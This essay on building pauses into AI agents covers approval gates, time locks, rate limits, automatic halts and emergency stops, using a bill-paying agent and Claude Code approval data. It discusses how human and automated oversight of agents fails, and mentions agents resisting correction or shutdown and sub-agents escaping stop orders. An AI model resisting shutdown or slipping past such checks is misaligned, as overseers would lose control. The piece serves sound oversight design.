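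An hour-long session also can't show what happens when people meet the same obstacle every day. They might learn to think at that point without being told, or they might learn to click through it, as people may do with an AI agent's permission prompts. One of the six designers coped with the first obstacles but gave up at the last, a cryptic metaphor in place of an idea. Kocaballi and colleagues call this friction fatigue, but the last obstacle may have been the hardest.

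Field evidence is scarce. Players at the chess clubs relied on the AI increasingly over 12 weeks. This suggests a risk in letting users choose how much help they get, but it doesn't show whether the effect of a compulsory pause fades. Clinicians at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi made fewer errors with software that interrupted them over serious problems. The software also described the suspected problem, so the interruption may not have contributed to the improvement. A clinic would have to compare the same warning with and without a compulsory stop to separate the two effects, and count errors for a year to see whether any benefit lasts.

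### When the AI is usually right

Like a doctor's veto, friction becomes harder to justify as AI improves. In the loan example, friction led the officer to catch an extra 30 percent of the wrong recommendations and reject an extra 7.5 percent of the right ones. If those effects stayed the same, friction would lead to 7.5 more right decisions per 100 loans with an AI that was right 60 percent of the time, but about 5.6 fewer with one that was right 95 percent of the time. The loss would be smaller if people rejected a smaller share of a better AI's right recommendations.

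One reply is to add friction only where the AI is likely to be wrong, as with the flags on uncertain loan predictions, or where one bad decision would do far more harm than one needless refusal. The calculation above counts every mistake equally, which would make no sense when comparing a foreclosure with an overdraft.

The chess experiment suggests that friction may also be worthwhile where people regularly have to continue without the AI, even if it slightly worsens the decisions they make with it. Although the AI's advice was extremely accurate, withholding the move it recommended helped players with the moves that followed, when they had no advice.

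A bank can find out which case it is in by giving its officers old loan files with known outcomes and the AI's recommendations attached, and randomly adding the friction to half the files. It should count the good recommendations that officers rejected as carefully as the bad ones they caught. It should also include some files with no recommendation.

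## Building slow stages into AI agents

The experiments on friction mostly gave people an AI's answer or draft and measured what they did with it. An AI agent can take hundreds of actions without producing a draft, so its designers have to decide in advance where it should stop, who should review its work, and how long the reviewer should have.

### One system, all five stages

An agent that pays a company's bills finds an invoice in an email (retrieval), matches it with an order and a delivery note (synthesis), concludes that the company owes the money (judgment) and sends an instruction to the bank (execution). Authorization may be a person clicking "approve" on a request to pay $1,840 to a paper supplier. That person has seen none of the earlier work, and the next request may appear a minute later.

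When people do this work, the file waits each time it passes from one desk to another, and someone may notice a problem. An agent has no such handovers, so it pauses only if somebody designs it to.

Agents also work alone for longer than they used to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. The agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. But the longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

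Few of an agent's actions need a pause. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's Claude models, only 0.8 percent of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions an hour would take about four irreversible ones. Claude also classified the actions, one at a time, so the figure could leave out harm that builds up over many reversible steps.

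### Why longer reasoning is not enough

Many AI models can spend more time reasoning before they act, which often makes them more accurate. A company might hope this extra reasoning could replace the time a person spends thinking.

Accuracy doesn't give a model authority. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, points out that a bank does not let a brilliant analyst sign for its treasury account, because ability and delegated power are separate. A company can let an agent pay small invoices, just as it can let a clerk pay them. The agent then has authority because the company granted it, and the company answers for the result, however long the agent spends computing.

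Longer reasoning also can't supply missing information. If a manager has promised to withhold a payment until the supplier repairs a machine, and nobody wrote that down, the agent won't discover it by thinking. The agent's extra time doesn't give human reviewers more time to check each item. It might even make them less careful, since people who waited longer for a chatbot's reply rated it as more thoughtful.

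A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes for people to catch, which is a good reason to have fewer pauses. But the model's accuracy is not evidence that a person has considered the decision.

### Sorting actions by reversibility and reach

Designers usually start by listing everything the agent can do. For each action, they ask whether anyone could undo it and how far its effects would reach, then choose how the agent should proceed.

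| | Affects only the agent's own work | Affects other people or systems |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Reorganise its notes: act at once | Change a shared calendar: act and tell those affected |
| Hard to undo | Delete the only copy of a file: ask first | Pay a supplier: ask first, or wait |

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who applies a similar rule. He lets Claude Code write his code without asking permission, but he checks each item when it reviews a colleague's code for him.

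Sorting actions takes little effort once someone has written the list, although the list needs updating whenever the agent gains a new tool. Sorting this way fails when the same action is harmless in one place and harmful in another. For example, deleting a file is easy to undo if there is a backup, and sending code to a shared store is routine unless the store is public, in which case it leaks the code. The software therefore has to check the circumstances just before the agent acts.

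A designer can also limit what an agent can affect with a *sandbox*, an isolated area where its tools can do little damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. A sandbox also isn't enough for an agent that pays bills, because the agent eventually has to send money outside it.

### Approving a plan before work starts

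With plan approval, the agent first investigates without changing anything and lists the steps it intends to take. The user corrects, approves or rejects the list. The agent then works within the approved plan and asks permission if it needs to do something else. This takes the user a few minutes at the start, and more if the agent has to plan again.

Users seem to take plans seriously. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3 percent of its requests to take a single action. Plans arrive less often, and users can compare them with what they wanted. But these rates don't show that people are better at finding errors in plans. Most single actions are safe and deserve approval, and someone may reject a sound plan because they have changed their mind. When Ghosh and colleagues planted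 mistakes in an AI's plans, they found no procedure that clearly helped people judge the resulting work.

A plan can also be reasonable when the user approves it and wrong by the time the agent carries it out. For example, a user might approve "Delete customers with no orders in five years", and the agent might then reach a region whose order dates are blank. The plan should state when the agent must check with the user again, such as when it is about to delete more than 200 records.

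### Approving single actions

An *approval gate* is a point at which a process stops until someone permits it to continue. The agent prepares an action, and the software holds it while showing a person what will happen and why. If the person approves, the software carries out only that action. A gate takes the reviewer's time and delays the agent's work until the reviewer responds.

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every command it ran and every file it changed. Anthropic's engineers found that this led to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97 percent of the requests, but that alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since a careful reviewer would also approve most of them.

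Planted errors are better evidence of how carefully people review an agent's requests. A research firm hired by Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in an artificial setting. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. A separate classifier that automatically reviews each action blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

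The testers refused only six commands that the automated check had allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, and missed 110. Human approval would therefore have added less than one percentage point to the share that the automated check stopped alone.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to justify asking users less often, so the result needs independent confirmation. The testers also had no work of their own to lose. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the sessions, and people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Still, the two results agree, and they fit what happens when any reviewer faces a long run of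 harmless items.

They are evidence against frequent one-click approvals, not against giving a person six minutes and the relevant documents. If an agent asked only about the 0.8 percent of actions that appear irreversible, someone supervising 1,000 actions would see eight requests. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Another option is to let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. In Anthropic's February figures, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code work without any approvals about 20 percent of the time, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of the agent's turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Users most commonly interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction.

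Anthropic interprets this as people supervising differently rather than less. That is plausible for a programmer who can read the agent's work as it appears and discard it later. But if an agent sends payments, a person may interrupt it only after the money has been sent.

Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification, and does so more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. These stops direct people's attention to places where the agent is unsure, but they can't help when the agent is confident and wrong.

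### A second approver

For especially harmful actions, a company can require approval from two people. Each reviews the evidence and decides without knowing the other's answer, and the action goes ahead only if both approve. This at least doubles the time people spend on review, and the work waits for the slower reviewer.

If two approvers each independently catch 80 percent of errors, together they catch 96 percent. But if each catches 13.6 percent, as the testers did, together they catch about 25 percent. The real figure could be lower, because each may assume the other has checked, or both may read the same wrong document. A second approver is most useful when they have different information. A warehouse manager, for example, may know whether the goods arrived.

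### Drafts that wait for release

An agent can also put its finished work in a holding area, where nothing takes effect until a person releases it. The person can read the whole result, change it and choose when to release it. According to Anthropic, agents update Adobe's pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries and send the finished changes to engineers for review. At Nuro, research agents work overnight and leave changes for people to review in the morning.

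An agent that saves its work as drafts for later review can keep working without waiting for a human, but the drafts pile up. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted automated checks completed about 25 percent more code changes. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, they would have a fifth less time for each change. The users who adopted the checks may have been more productive anyway, but a company that lets agents work overnight should expect more drafts to review in the morning.

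A finished draft is also tempting to accept, and releasing 60 drafts with one click is no better than approving 60 requests without reading them. The software can help by putting the few uncertain items first and linking each to its source.

### A wait during which someone can cancel

A *time lock* is a fixed wait between authorization and execution, during which an action can still be cancelled. The software records what is about to happen, notifies the people who might object, and starts a timer. The action goes ahead unless someone with the power to cancel it does so before the time runs out. No further approval is needed, so a time lock can cover hundreds of actions while taking up almost no working time.

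Some blockchain projects use time locks to delay changes to their software. Token holders vote on a change, and if it passes, it takes effect after a set period, often about two days. During that time, anyone who objects can withdraw their money or ask whoever has the power to cancel the change to do so.

A time lock works only if someone examines the change during the wait, and it should not delay a command to stop. An accident at Compound, a blockchain lending service, shows why. In September 2021, a change with an unnoticed bug passed both the vote and the waiting period. The software then began giving some users far too many tokens, worth tens of millions of dollars in total. The repair had to go through the same process, which took about a week.

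### Checking that the facts are still current

Information can also go out of date during a delay. Suppose a clerk approves an invoice on Monday and the supplier cancels it on Tuesday. If the agent pays on Wednesday without checking the invoice again, it acts on an approval that was correct on Monday but is now wrong.

Just before an irreversible action, the software should fetch the important facts again and compare them with what the approver saw. If the amount, the payee or the balance owed has changed, it should cancel the action or send it back for approval. Anthropic added such a check for commands that could discard unsaved changes to code. The automated check now receives the current state of the files before allowing or blocking the command.

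Checking the records again takes a computer moments, but it finds only changes that somebody has recorded. Rereading the target database before the strike on Minab would have returned the same outdated entry, so an agent's important records also need an age limit.

### Rate limits and automatic halts

A *rate limit* caps how much an agent may do in a given time. The software counts the agent's actions, or adds up their value, and holds the next one when the total reaches the cap. The most that can go wrong is then roughly

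largest loss = limit per hour × hours until someone notices

An agent limited to $150,000 of payments an hour can misdirect at most $450,000 in three hours. On busy days, however, the cap also delays legitimate payments. If the company raises it to handle the end-of-month rush, it gets less protection on quiet days.

An automatic halt stops the agent when a measurement suggests a fault, as a circuit breaker stops trading on a stock exchange. For the bill-paying agent, the measurement could be the share of payments that banks return, or the total paid to one supplier compared with last month. Claude Code returns to manual approvals after the automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. People must then approve actions themselves, which the testers did badly, though someone who has just seen three blocks has more reason to check carefully.

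A halt can also leave a job half finished. If the agent has sent 200 payments but recorded only 150, restarting it could pay 50 suppliers twice. So the software should record each payment before it starts the next. Choosing the limit that triggers a halt is hard too, because a company that has to investigate a false alarm every morning will soon raise it.

### Five hundred invoices a day

These designs work better together than alone. Suppose an agent pays 500 invoices a day, and a person needs six minutes to check one properly. Checking them all would take 50 hours, a full day's work for more than six people. Instead, the company has a person check only the 40 that are large or involve new payees, which takes four hours. The agent pays the other 460 after a 24-hour hold, during which staff can cancel the payments.

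An example with invented figures can show whether this is sensible. Suppose 1 percent of invoices contain an error, an error loses 40 percent of the invoice's value on average, and a check catches 80 percent of errors. The 40 invoices average $20,000 each and the others $500, and a reviewer costs $40 an hour.

| Invoices | Number a day | Hours of checking | Cost of checking | Loss that checking prevents |
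|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large or to a new payee | 40 | 4 | $160 | $2,560 |
| All others | 460 | 46 | $1,840 | $736 |

Checking the 40 saves 16 times what it costs, while checking the rest would cost more than twice what it saves. The company is right to treat the two groups differently, even though this lets more errors through. About 4.6 of the held invoices contain an error each day, and holding them doesn't by itself catch any of those errors. Suppliers will probably complain if they are paid too little, but they may not notice for months if they are paid twice.

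Some of the errors the company misses are more serious than the table shows. If the agent reads $48,000 as $4,800, the invoice may no longer count as large, so the reviewer may never see it. The same can happen if the agent confuses a new supplier with an old one that has a similar name. The company should therefore decide which invoices to review using the amount and payee on the original order, which the agent did not write.

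A fault that affects many small invoices is worse. Suppose 60 of the 460 are in Canadian dollars, and after an update the agent pays them as if they were in US dollars. At 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, it overpays a typical C$500 invoice by US$140. No single payment looks unusual, but the company loses US$8,400 a day, or US$168,000 over 20 working days.

A random sample would probably reveal this. Checking 20 of the 460 held invoices takes another two hours, and the sample has a 94 percent chance of including at least one in Canadian dollars. If the reviewer spots the problem, the hold gives the company time to cancel all 60. The company needs both steps, because the sample alone would reveal the fault only after the money had gone, and the hold alone would just delay the payments by a day. The sample has only about a 4 percent chance of including any particular invoice, so it is unlikely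 to catch a single mistake. Software can find duplicates with less effort by comparing every invoice with those already paid.

The company now spends six hours a day on checking instead of 50. It should count the hold in working hours, because 24 hours from Friday evening ends on Saturday, when nobody is there to cancel anything. It should also find out whether its reviewers really spend six minutes on each check. If they caught only 5 percent of errors, as testers did after they had seen 50 requests, checking the 40 large invoices would save only as much as it costs, $160 a day.

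### What developers promise

Developers mostly combine these designs. When OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it promised that the agent would ask before making a purchase or taking another action with real consequences, and that users would have to watch some tasks, such as sending email. Anthropic has reduced requests for approval in coding. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and small-team plans have used the automated check by default instead of asking about each action. The check stops irreversible or destructive actions and those directed outside the user's own systems. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has an automatic review mode.

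Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its MAI models on September 14, 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes the code's rules for agents. An agent must have an agreed stopping condition before it works alone, and it may not continue past that point or restart without new authorization. It must show people any lasting change before making it. It must fail a task that it can finish only by seriously violating the code.

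The draft also forbids models to resist correction or shutdown. Any other AI system a model delegates work to must accept the same limits and obey the same order to stop, according to IT-Online's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026). Otherwise, if an agent had split its invoices among five others, stopping only that agent would leave the other five paying them.

These rules are specific enough for a customer to test. But Microsoft was not yet using the draft to train its models, and it planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code also doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, so a customer needs to know which model each feature uses. Hennis advises customers to treat the code as evidence of what Microsoft intends, not as a control.

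### Stopping an agent mid-task

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants the controls to work even if the model doesn't follow its code. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) describes an article he posted on X in October. Nadella argues that companies should treat advanced models like powerful insiders, who can make mistakes without meaning harm. He wants someone with the right authority to be able to halt a model at any point. He also argues that the limits on what a model can access and do should lie outside the model, and that no model should check its own work.

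The last two requirements would help in the invoice example, where the agent could misread an invoice and so not send it to the reviewer. A spending limit in the bank's software would apply even if the agent misread the amount. Microsoft sells business software and AI services, so Nadella has a commercial interest in how companies contain their agents, but the engineering argument doesn't depend on that.

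An emergency stop, unlike a planned pause, depends on somebody noticing a problem, so it suits a task that takes hours, such as moving a company's files, better than a payment that takes a second. Someone with the authority to use the stop must be on duty and know that they are allowed to stop first and investigate later. Knight Capital's technicians lost 45 minutes because nobody had settled that in advance.

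### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets a similar requirement for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or rank job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a button or similar control. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

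For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article generally also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is the only specific slow stage it prescribes. For other systems, it sets no minimum review time and does not require a person to approve each decision. A lender could provide a stop button and train its reviewers but still give each reviewer 300 applications a day, although a regulator might reasonably doubt that such oversight was effective.

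Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it. The new date is December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that only pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk, so its owner would have to decide where it should pause without guidance from Article 14.

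### Will competition remove the pauses?

The obvious objection to slow stages is that competition will eliminate them. A company whose agents wait for approval will finish later than a rival whose agents don't, and a developer whose agent keeps asking questions will lose customers to one whose agent just does the work. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users who must approve every step can't start a large task and walk away.

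Users' behaviour supports the objection. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules approving some commands in advance, and that share was rising by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all approval requests turned off. People found the requests annoying and were allowed to remove them.

In this case the loss may have been small, because the approval requests caught so few dangerous commands. Replacing them with an automated check apparently made the agent both faster and safer. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted the check because tired engineers were starting to turn off approvals entirely. Since mid-May, about 10 percent of its sessions had included at least one blocked action. So one remedy is to use a pause that people will tolerate, even if it's less thorough in theory than one they would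 turn off.

Competition also pushes companies hardest to remove a pause when a customer is waiting, as with a loan, or when the first to act wins, as in trading. They have little reason to remove a pause that uses time nobody needed. An invoice due in 30 days can wait an extra day without the supplier noticing, and code written overnight can wait until morning.

In those cases, a company that slows down alone is at a disadvantage, so the rule has to bind its competitors too. Nadella wants industry standards for containing advanced models. Standards can spread faster than laws, but a company under pressure can ignore a voluntary one. Article 14 will bind everyone who sells high-risk systems in the EU, but not until the end of 2027 at the earliest, and it leaves most pauses up to the designer.

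Making companies pay for their agents' mistakes would have a wider effect, because each company could choose the pauses that prevent the most harm for their cost. British banks, for example, gained a reason to phone customers about suspicious payments when they became responsible for refunding most fraud victims. Liability is weaker when victims can't trace the harm to a particular agent, or when the harm is too large for the company to repay.

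Regulators and customers can also ask for evidence that a pause works. A company could plant harmless errors among the items its staff approve, as the research firm did with the testers, and report how many they catch. A pause that catches only one in 20 delays work with almost no benefit. If staff catch most of the errors, the company can weigh that rate against the time it would save by removing the pause.
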